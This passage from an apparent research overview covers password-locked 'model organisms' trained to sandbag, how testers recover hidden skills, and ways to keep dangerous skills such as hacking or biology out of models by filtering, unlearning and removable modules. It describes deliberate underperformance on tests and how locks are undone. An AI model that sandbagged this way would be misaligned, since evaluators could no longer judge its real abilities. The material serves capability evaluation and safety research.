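Training steadily pushes the model to stop producing French, while its knowledge of French erodes through random drift. A learning rate ten times lower makes suppression ten times slower but erosion a hundred times slower. Experiments with an artificial grammar confirmed both relationships. The slower erosion may be why Jain and colleagues found old skills more intact after gentle fine-tuning.

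In the same experiments, keeping the weights close to their pretrained values slowed or prevented the erosion without affecting the suppression. A developer who does this to preserve a model's useful abilities may also preserve the unwanted one.

The 100-step figure applies to one small model, so we can't use it to predict when a commercial model would lose a language. Refusal training also differs from training on English alone. A model that learns to decline translation requests may still use Hungarian in other training examples, which would help preserve its ability in the language.

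However, a skill that does not return with further training may still be in the model. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts concerned invented people, recall of the old ones collapsed, recovered as training continued and then slowly declined. When the new facts concerned real products, recall never recovered during training, but the team could restore most of the old facts by subtracting the largest single component from the change in each weight matrix. Subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. Fine-tuning had shifted the old facts together in one direction, which blocked recall but preserved the differences between them.

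When a behaviour returns quickly, this shows that the weights still held something useful, but not that the old mechanism had survived intact under a wrapper. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models whose refusals researchers had suppressed by editing the weights. Later fine-tuning restored 69% of the refusing behaviour but reversed only about 1% of the edit, because the models had learned another way to refuse.

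## Experimental models with a deliberately hidden skill

A tester who gets a refusing model to answer usually can't tell whether the answers are its best. If the model translates 60% of sentences correctly, that may be all it can do, or a better elicitation method might have raised the figure to 90%. To tell the difference, the tester has to know the model's full ability, which outsiders don't know for a commercial model. Researchers therefore build models with a hidden skill whose full level they know, and measure how much of it each elicitation method recovers.

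### Making and scoring a password-locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the password-locked model in 2024. It performs a task well only when the prompt contains a set password. They made each one from a strong model and a much weaker one:

1. They fine-tuned the strong model to do the task as well as possible and collected its answers.
2. They fine-tuned the weak model to attempt the same task, so that its answers were poor but serious.
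3. They paired each problem with a strong answer when the prompt contained the password, and with a weak answer when it did not.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets of pairs.

Some other phrase appeared where the password would go in 80% of the prompts paired with weak answers, so the model had to learn the specific password rather than respond to any extra text.

A locked model answers every question, but no better than the weak model would, so it looks to a tester without the password as if it never learned the skill. In the formula s = (1 − r) × a, a password lock lowers the accuracy a, whereas refusal training raises the refusal rate r.

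The researchers do have the password, so they can measure the accuracy that a perfect method of elicitation should reach. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, score recovery as

R = (a<sub>after</sub> − a<sub>locked</sub>) / (a<sub>password</sub> − a<sub>locked</sub>),

where the three accuracies are those after elicitation, before elicitation and with the password. "Sandbagging" in their title means deliberately doing badly on a test, and a "model organism" is a model built to show a behaviour that researchers want to study. If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 65% after elicitation, R is 45/60, or 0.75. R can exceed 1 if the elicitation also teaches the model something new. It is unreliable when the lock hides little, because with a gap of only 5 points, an error of 2 points in the final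 score changes R by 0.4.

### A few good examples

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks, then fine-tuned them on correct answers without using the password.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Good examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder | A handful |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math | A handful |
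| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder | A handful, but short of full recovery |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral | A few hundred |

On tasks that need long answers, one example often restored most of the hidden skill, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions probably took more examples because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

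The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below the level they reached with the password, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens the evidence from some of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on answers from an earlier Claude. On the code explanations, training on the reference answers also left the models below their password level, but training on the strong model's answers closed the gap.

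One version used language as the lock instead of a password. The model solved mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish, where it also had to use a different notation. It was shown no good Spanish solutions during locking, but a few were enough to restore its skill in Spanish.

### Why unlocking one skill unlocked others

Training on examples from one subject also restored skills in others. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the rest, and in a model locked on both mathematics and programming, examples of either helped with the other. The effect remained when each subject had its own password, though it varied by subject on the multiple-choice questions.

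Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the general difference between right and wrong answers is more prominent inside the model than the same difference within a single subject, such as biology. If so, training on correct biology answers pushes the model towards answering correctly in every subject. A lock controlled by a single switch would behave this way, much like the wrapper described in "What fine-tuning leaves in the model".

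The locks with separate passwords worked less well from the start. Compared with models that had one password for everything, these models did better without the password and worse with it, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart. Part of the spread may therefore reflect poor locks, which makes this a weaker test. A later experiment with a narrower lock, described below, found no such spread.

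### Rewards instead of examples

A tester may have no good examples but still be able to recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a program to see if it works. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning for this situation. In one, the locked model answered 640 problems, and the team fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers and repeated the process.

This training recovered most of the skill in writing code and explaining errors. It did much worse on mathematics, because the weak model that the locked model imitated hardly ever solved a problem. The model trains on 64 of its 640 answers, so if 10% of the 640 are correct, about all 64 can be good, but if only 1% are correct, about six are good and the other 58 are bad. When the lock produced random text, no answers were worth rewarding. Training first on a few examples of middling quality helped a good deal.

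Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that later, strongly locked models could resist reinforcement learning meant to recover the hidden skill, although fine-tuning on good examples restored it.

Combining the two kinds of training can work even when the supervisors are weaker than the model. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports tests of this on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, the model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had learned to give plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time when its system prompt told it to. The supervisors were GPT-4o mini and the even weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

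Fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's answers stopped the model from deliberately answering badly, and reinforcement learning then brought out its full skill. Fine-tuning alone came close to this result only when the supervisor was moderately weaker than the model. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit flaws in the grading. The combination depended on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use, because a model that can tell them apart may perform well in training and go back to answering badly afterwards.

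### A blind test

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models had a lock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic gave five models to a team of testers who did not know which ones were locked. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on a wide range of tasks, and Oak only on computer-security puzzles. Oak's "password" was the number of spaces used to indent the description of its tools.

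At first the testers could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but not train the models. They misjudged four of the five and concluded that only Cedar was safe to release. They put a 95% probability on Yew hiding its abilities. Yew was an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a larger model. The testers may have exaggerated the figure because the rules of the game rewarded confident judgements, but they clearly thought Yew was hiding abilities it didn't have.

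In the next phase, the testers fine-tuned models on a single correct answer to a task, written by a stronger model. Cedar then performed better than it did with its password, and the testers identified it correctly. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's security puzzles. Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, and Oak's success rate rose by about 35 percentage points.

Oak's password raised its success rate by only 13 points, so its R was about 2.7 by the formula above. The example had done more than undo the lock. It may have taught Oak something or brought out an ability that the password did not. Models with no lock sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 points on difficult science questions. An improvement after training therefore doesn't prove that anyone had hidden a skill.

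Training on a single science example raised Cedar's success at the security puzzles by 17 points, but training on a different task did nothing for Oak on those puzzles. The easy spread of gains from one subject to another in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments therefore seems to depend on a broad lock. The testers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on the tasks mostly got worse, so a model that no longer refuses may still be giving poor answers.

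### Reference grafting

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) change the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights, to avoid teaching it anything new.

Le and colleagues found a direction in this activity much as Wang and colleagues found the refusal direction, by comparing a locked model's average vectors with and without its password. The model's position along this direction controls whether its answers are good or bad. Grafting runs the model without the password but sets that position to the value it would have with the password. This adds no information about the question, so any correct answer must come from what the model already knows.

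Earlier attempts to steer locked models mostly failed, and Le and colleagues can explain why. In one small model, accuracy stayed low until the model's internal activity had moved about 60% of the way to its password value, and then it jumped. Earlier methods pushed the activity in the right direction by a fixed amount, which might not be enough to reach that threshold.

Le and colleagues tested grafting on eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school-level science questions. Grafting recovered between 90% and 101% of the hidden accuracy on questions held back for testing, and in the main comparison it averaged at least 94% on every model. Fine-tuning averaged 90% to 103%. Setting the position along a random direction recovered almost nothing, so not just any disturbance would have broken the lock.

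Results were less consistent on programming. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% on three models specialised in code, but only 39% on Qwen3-4B, a general reasoning model. The same edit also cut Qwen's success rate with the password by 22 points, so it damaged the skill as well as revealing it.

The method's main limitation is that someone must first get the model to answer well a few times. Two to five pairs of good and bad cases were enough to find the direction, but Le and colleagues used the password to get the good cases. Without the password, they recovered only about 28% of a hidden skill in hazardous subjects. However, a direction found with harmless science questions also restored answers about dangerous biology, so a tester need not collect dangerous examples.

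The direction also depends on how the model came to answer badly. A direction taken from a model that was only instructed to answer badly recovered about 0% of the hidden skill in a model fine-tuned to answer badly.

In their companion study, Tan and colleagues examined which layer of the network to edit. Early layers encode whether the model should answer badly, and a later layer uses that information to determine the answer. The edit must come late enough that later layers cannot restore the instruction, but before the answer is determined. Editing one well-chosen layer restored the skill in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

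### Circuit-broken models

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a defence against harmful outputs, trains a model so that certain prompts push its internal activity far from its normal state. To make a circuit-broken model, researchers first lock a model with a password and then apply this training to prompts without the password. Many layers then disrupt the activity, so a correction at one layer doesn't last.

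Tan and colleagues' single-layer edit had a median recovery of 2% on such models. On Le and colleagues' model, grafting at several layers slightly lowered accuracy (a recovery of −11%), and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The skill was still intact, since the model scored within 4 points of the original when given the password, and removing the weights added by circuit breaking restored the ordinary lock.

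Tan and colleagues fully restored the skill in circuit-broken models by giving them a stored copy of the internal activity that the password produces, which proves that the skill was still there. Surprisingly, a copy made from a wrong password of the same form worked just as well, so a tester might not need the real password. The wrong password may have worked because the team's training prompts contained either the right password or none, so the models never had to tell a right password from a wrong one. Greenblatt and colleagues had included wrong phrases in training to teach their models that distinction.

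The choice of test can also make recovery look better than it is. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model published by other researchers, and it appeared to recover 89% of the skill when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share of the skill recovered in coherent answers was 35%.

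### Which lock resisted which method

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared password-locked and circuit-broken models directly in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. Their own method examines attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They measured which heads' activity varied together across 400 questions and sorted the heads into groups. When models answered badly on purpose, the connections within these groups weakened in all four models and with all four ways of forming the groups.

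The team then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. One model, Mistral-24B, answered 24% of the MMLU questions correctly when the prompt told it to do badly. Switching those heads off raised this to 53%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not help. Learning small adjustments to the heads from four correct examples, instead of switching them off, raised accuracy to 71%.

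The comparison of locks used two versions of a Mistral model, a base model and one trained to follow instructions, and did not use the passwords. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
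| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Simple prompting recovered the hidden skill in the password-locked models, but fine-tuning largely did not. In the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning recovered it, as did writing the start of the model's reply, but worked examples did not. No method fully worked on the circuit-broken instruct model, though adjusting its attention heads worked best. Adding noise did not recover the skill in any of the four models.

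Fine-tuning worked poorly on the password locks, which seems to contradict the findings of Greenblatt and colleagues and of Le and colleagues. The number of examples may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Taylor and colleagues succeeded with one, but their example was a full written solution rather than just an answer letter.

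Results also differ across studies for circuit-broken models. Fine-tuning hardly helped the one that Le and colleagues built, but it brought the base model in this comparison to 58%. Models made by the same general method can evidently differ a lot, so the labels "password-locked" and "circuit-broken" don't reliably indicate how strong a lock is.

### How far the locks resemble real refusals

All these experiments teach a model to hide a skill by imitating a weaker model, but nobody teaches commercial models to refuse this way. The hidden skill could therefore be easier or harder to recover than one suppressed by real refusal training.

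There are good reasons to think a hidden skill is easier to recover from these experimental models than from a real one. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a password gives the model a simple rule to learn, whereas a real model's reasons for hiding a skill may depend on context in complicated ways. They had also trained their models to do the task especially well, which may have made the good answers easier to recover. And because the password-locked models imitated a weak model that was trying to answer correctly, they sometimes got an answer right, which gave reinforcement learning correct answers to reward, while a real model hiding a skill might never get one right.

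One version of the objection is that a lock added by fine-tuning is only superficial. To test this, they trained very small models to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models had the lock from the start of training, and others got it afterwards by fine-tuning. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small. So, at least in this toy task, a lock present from the start is only moderately harder to remove. "Keeping a capability out during training" covers stronger measures at that stage.

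Narrow training may make these models unusual test cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that in 33 purpose-built models, such training left much stronger internal traces than ordinary chat training would. A method that finds a hidden skill through these traces might therefore fail on a commercial model. To reduce the traces, the paper proposes mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, and recommends checking these as well as the hidden behaviour.

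In other ways a lock may be harder to undo than a refusal. A user can see a refusal and try another wording, which is often enough, as in the GPT-4o voice experiments. Cedar gave no sign that it could do better, and changing the prompt hardly helped. Taylor and colleagues had deliberately made it difficult to catch. Greenblatt and colleagues made no effort to block workarounds in their models, and they warn that this makes the models a poor test of prompting methods.

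A password lock also helps preserve the skill, because half of a locked model's training consists of doing the task well with the password. A model that only learns to refuse gets no such practice, so its skill may erode, as skill in French did in Luo and colleagues' experiment. We therefore can't infer from high recovery in a locked model how much skill remains in a model after long refusal training.

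Niyigaba and colleagues found some direct evidence that answering badly and refusing are different inside a model. When they told two models never to answer the question, the connections between attention heads changed much less than when the models gave wrong answers on purpose. In Mistral-24B, the measure of these connections fell by at most 0.18 percentage points with refusals and by at least 1.08 with deliberate errors. The models were instructed to refuse, not trained to, but the result suggests that a method that detects one behavior may miss the other.

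Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that hides an ability in pursuit of its own goals might adapt to attempts to elicit that ability, which their locked models could not do. This seriously limits what these experiments can show about deceptive models. It matters less for ordinary refusal training, where the developer chose what to suppress and the model has no evident reason to resist elicitation.

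### Judging what a refusing model can do

An outside tester has no password to unlock a commercial model's full accuracy, but the developer can keep a copy from before refusal training and use its accuracy as the known ceiling. Suppose that copy translated 80% of Hungarian sentences correctly. If the finished model gets 4% overall because it refuses, and 76% after fine-tuning on ten good translations, R is (76 − 4)/(80 − 4), or about 0.95, so refusal training has removed almost none of the skill. Fine-tuning a similar model that never learned Hungarian on the same ten translations would show how much the translations themselves taught.

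The examples should be correct, come from the task being tested, and show the work in full where possible. Oak's narrow lock suggests that a result for one dangerous skill may not hold for another. If the task has only short answers, a few hundred examples are safer than four. Where experts can't supply good examples, the best-supported substitute is weaker examples followed by reinforcement learning. The developer should also have the model write out its answers, because the circuit-broken models could favour the right multiple-choice letter and still write nonsense.

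Taylor and colleagues recommend this sort of training even when no one suspects a hidden skill. Bringing out a model's best performance is easier than finding out why it was doing badly, and the performance matters more than the reason for deciding whether a skill is dangerous.

A high score after such training is strong evidence that anyone who can fine-tune the model can recover the skill, but a low score is weaker evidence that the skill is gone. Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model still had nearly all of the skill, yet fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of it. A developer with a similar result should try other methods before saying that the model can't do the task.

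## Keeping a capability out during training

Fine-tuning can hide a skill while leaving nearly all of it in the weights, so some developers try to keep the skill out of the finished model. They can leave the relevant material out of the training data, or arrange the training so that the skill ends up in a part of the network they can delete. Others train a finished model to unlearn the skill. The best test of any of these methods is to measure how much training it takes to restore the skill, and compare that with how much a model that never saw the material would need to learn it.

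### Less hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model. When Moonshot announced the open-weight model in October 2026, it planned to publish the full weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the company did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

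Moonshot could not have relied on the refusals of its previous model, Kimi K3. According to the US standards institute NIST, American and British government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. K3 was not yet among the best models at such work. It reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

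*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's new model became steadily better at exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced part of the skill to security material mixed into the general data of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the rest to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

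To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Both were tested on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

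The further training raised the score by 47.7 points with the cuts and would have raised it by 57.2 without them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. They did double the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can make up for some of that by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts, and the version without the cuts on about 54%. The released model would then need four or five attempts to match the other version's success rate over three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, though, and some may be beyond the released model however often it tries.

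DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%, according to Moonshot. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro's score from above this rival's to below it, which fits Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier. However, an attacker who wants a more capable model can download DeepSeek's instead.

Most of the skill remained after the cuts, probably because hacking is largely programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with unexpected input, write a short program, run it and learn from the error messages. It practises all of this when it fixes ordinary bugs. Suppose a program reserves room for 100 characters but accepts 200. A model that can find and fix this mistake understands much of what an attacker needs to know. It may lack specialised knowledge, such as how to get past an operating system's defences, but it can work some of that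 out from the source code.

K3.1 Pro also started with whatever knowledge K3 had. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training. The cuts could limit what the extra training added to K3's knowledge of security but could not remove that knowledge.

K3.1 Pro's ordinary programming ability seems to have suffered little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, it scored 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing K3.1 Pro with the version without the cuts on the same test would measure the harm better.

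### Unlearning a finished model

A developer who discovers an unwanted skill after training can no longer leave anything out, and pretraining a large model again is very expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative. It usually requires a "forget set" of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" that represents what the model should keep. In the simplest version, the developer minimises

L = λ × loss(retain set) − loss(forget set),

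where λ controls how strongly the training protects wanted skills. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly. This is gradient ascent, which He and colleagues also tried against cheating. It has no natural stopping point, because the loss on the forget set can always go higher, and it can damage the model's other abilities.

Other methods have a definite target. MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word of a forget text. If the model gives word i the probability p<sub>i</sub>, its uncertainty is

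H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>,

which is highest when every word in the vocabulary is equally likely. RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's internal activity. It pushes the vectors that represent forget texts towards a random vector and tries to keep those for other texts unchanged.

A model may seem to know nothing about the subject after such training, but none of these methods requires the network to remove its knowledge. A patch of the kind people proposed in December 2022 can satisfy the training, for example by scrambling the output when the text is about virology. If an attacker then fine-tunes the model on a few virology papers, the training rewards it for undoing the patch, which may also bring back facts that those papers don't mention.

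*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples quickly restored unlearned skills. Ordinary further training can also bring suppressed behaviour back, even without an attacker.

### Filtering the data from the start

A model can't recover knowledge it never had, so one approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for open-weight models, using knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They searched the data for telltale terms and used a classifier to choose which of the flagged documents to remove. They then pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

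The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones in unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models withstood when developers added the protection after training.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could apply the missing knowledge when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering keeps certain facts from the model but leaves its ability to read and reason intact, so it can explain a document that the user pastes in. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model doesn't possess the capability, because the prompt supplies the knowledge, but the user may still get a working answer. Filtering is most useful when the information is hard to find, and less useful against someone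 who already has the documents and needs help understanding them.

Roland and colleagues also cite 2025 research in which Anthropic found filtering highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such knowledge is probably easier to filter out than hacking skills, because more of it consists of specific facts that a model can't work out from general texts.

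Filtering becomes expensive when a company wants several versions of a model, because it has to pretrain a separate model for each combination of skills. A vaccine laboratory, for instance, may need the virology that the public version lacks, so the company would have to pretrain a second model.

### A removable module for each subject

Roland and colleagues, who include researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, developed a method that produces all the versions in one training run. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a language model contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes the vector for each token. GRAM keeps this as the core and places smaller MLPs beside it, one for each restricted subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

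h<sub>out</sub> = Σ m<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>).

Here h<sub>in</sub> is the vector that enters, E<sub>1</sub> is the core MLP and the other E<sub>i</sub> are the modules. The switch m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. Training works as follows:

1. The developers label each training text as general or as belonging to a restricted subject, such as virology.
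2. On general text, the core learns. Some of the time the developers also switch on a random module, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.
3. On a virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the errors, but the core learns from them only some of the time.
4. After training, the developers switch off the modules that a user should not have. Before an open-weight release, they can delete them.

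In the main experiments, the core learned from 30% or 50% of the restricted batches. If it learned from every virology text, it would store much of the virology, and switching off the module would remove little. But these texts also contain material that improves the core's general abilities, which it would miss if it never learned from them.

Switching a module off does not delete it, so if a company keeps the complete model on its servers, a thief who steals the weights can turn every module back on.

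### How to read the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. To score another model, they find the point at which the ordinary model had the same loss:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach that loss / its full training.

A ratio of 0.8 on virology means that a model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 80% of the way through its training. The ratio does not measure how much of the knowledge the model has. Models usually improve most at the beginning of training, so a model at 0.8 may predict the papers only slightly worse than the fully trained ordinary model.

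The team first tried GRAM on tiny 26-million-parameter models, trained on two million synthetic children's stories about 48 topics. They treated four topics, including encounters with aliens, as restricted. For comparison, they trained filtered models and applied MaxEnt to a model that had learned from all the stories. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic.

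| Method | General stories | Removed topics before the attack | Removed topics after the attack | Share of the gap to 1.0 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |

Models that have never read a story on the removed topics can still score 0.78 because stories about other topics taught them grammar, dialogue and the usual shape of a children's story. These account for much of what it takes to predict the next word. In this experiment, 0.78 is roughly the score of a model with no specific knowledge of the topic, and 0.87 shows how much the attack can teach such a model.

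GRAM did about as well as leaving the stories out. The attack raised the unlearned model's score from 0.84 to 0.98, almost level with a model that had no restrictions. Since the models faced the same attack, most of this extra recovery probably came from knowledge still in the weights. The unlearned model's scores are uncertain by about ±0.05 or 0.06, so its lead over the filtered models before the attack could be chance, but its lead afterward is too large for that.

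A low score on removed topics is useful only if the model still does well on other topics. An older modular design called DEMix scored 0.30 on removed topics after the attack, but it scored 0.25 on general stories. It has no shared core, so each module had to learn the basics of language by itself from limited data.

In the same small models, letting the core learn from restricted text improved performance on general stories, but also on the topics the developers wanted to remove. When the core never learned from that text, the ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.78 on removed topics after the attack. When it always did, both ratios were 0.97.

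### Real subjects, missing labels and larger models

The team then trained models of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, both on the subjects the model was meant to keep and on those it was meant to lose. Fine-tuning again reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt. This fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens per subject, just over 1% of what the ordinary model had seen on that subject. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the skill even from a filtered model.

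Filtering took five training runs to produce five versions. GRAM used no more compute than one ordinary run, and each active module added 10% to the size of the MLPs. Developers can switch on the four modules in any combination, so one GRAM model provides 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 versions.

A simpler approach is to train a model on general data only and then train a small add-on for each restricted subject. This worked about as well as GRAM on the real subjects when only one add-on was active. With several active at once, its performance generally fell, while GRAM's stayed steady.

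GRAM had its clearest advantage when labels were missing. In another experiment, with 400-million-parameter models, the team hid the labels on half the training data. The filter treated unlabelled virology as general text, so the model learned it. The average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM, though GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise in a subject, training on similar unlabelled text mostly changes that module. Tolerating missing labels would be valuable in practice, because no company can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

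Both filtering and GRAM worked better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Small models mainly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text. Larger models also learn the details of virology, so they lose more when the virology papers are left out. Larger models also resisted the attack better, though partly because the attacker always had half a million tokens while the training data grew about a hundredfold.

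These results cover pretraining only. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill grew a great deal after pretraining, which is some reason to worry.

The tests also measured how well the models predict text, which for cybersecurity was research papers. A model that predicts these papers badly might still be able to find a flaw in a program, because it learned programming from the general data. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a wanted skill from an unwanted one when the two overlap heavily.

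### Suppression steps during pretraining

Even careful filtering leaves traces of a subject in the training data. Biology articles, for example, contain some medicine, and removing them all would also remove the biology. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested whether developers can get more protection by using some of the removed documents as negative examples.

They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A classifier ranked educational web pages by medical content, and Glarou and Jaggi removed the highest-ranked pages, up to 20% of the text. They pretrained models on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they inserted one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of what they had removed. In simplified form, the two kinds of step change the weights θ as follows:

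- ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × gradient of the loss on general text;
- suppression step: θ ← θ + cη × gradient of the loss on medical text.

An ordinary step makes the model better at predicting general text, and a suppression step makes it worse at predicting medical text. The learning rate η sets the size of an ordinary step, and c makes the suppression steps larger. The value of c was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. Glarou and Jaggi tracked momentum separately for the two kinds of step, so momentum from one did not carry over directly into the other.

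Gradient ascent did less harm to general abilities here than it often does in a finished model, perhaps because the ordinary training steps between suppression steps repaired damage to wanted skills.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the skill to a set level, whereas Roland and colleagues had measured how much of the skill a fixed attack restored. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted other PubMed papers as well as a model pretrained on the unfiltered data. They counted the tokens this took, using the learning rate and schedule that got there fastest.

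They compared DETER against filtering alone, RMU applied to the filtered model, and a finer filter that hides individual medical words instead of removing whole pages. The table shows the results for the largest models, which have about 1.03 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much the loss on correct answers to test questions rose compared with the unfiltered model, so a higher number means worse performance.

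| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge | PubMed tokens to restore medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pages | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering words | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering pages, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

RMU damaged medical answers the most, but an attacker needed only 0.05 million more tokens to undo it than to teach medicine to the filtered model. A developer who judged the methods by their medical scores before an attack would therefore choose RMU over DETER, although DETER took about 14 times as many tokens to undo. The comparison also favored RMU because it was applied to a model that had already been trained without most of the medical pages.

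DETER's advantage over filtering grew with the size of the model:

| Parameters | Tokens to restore medicine after filtering | After DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

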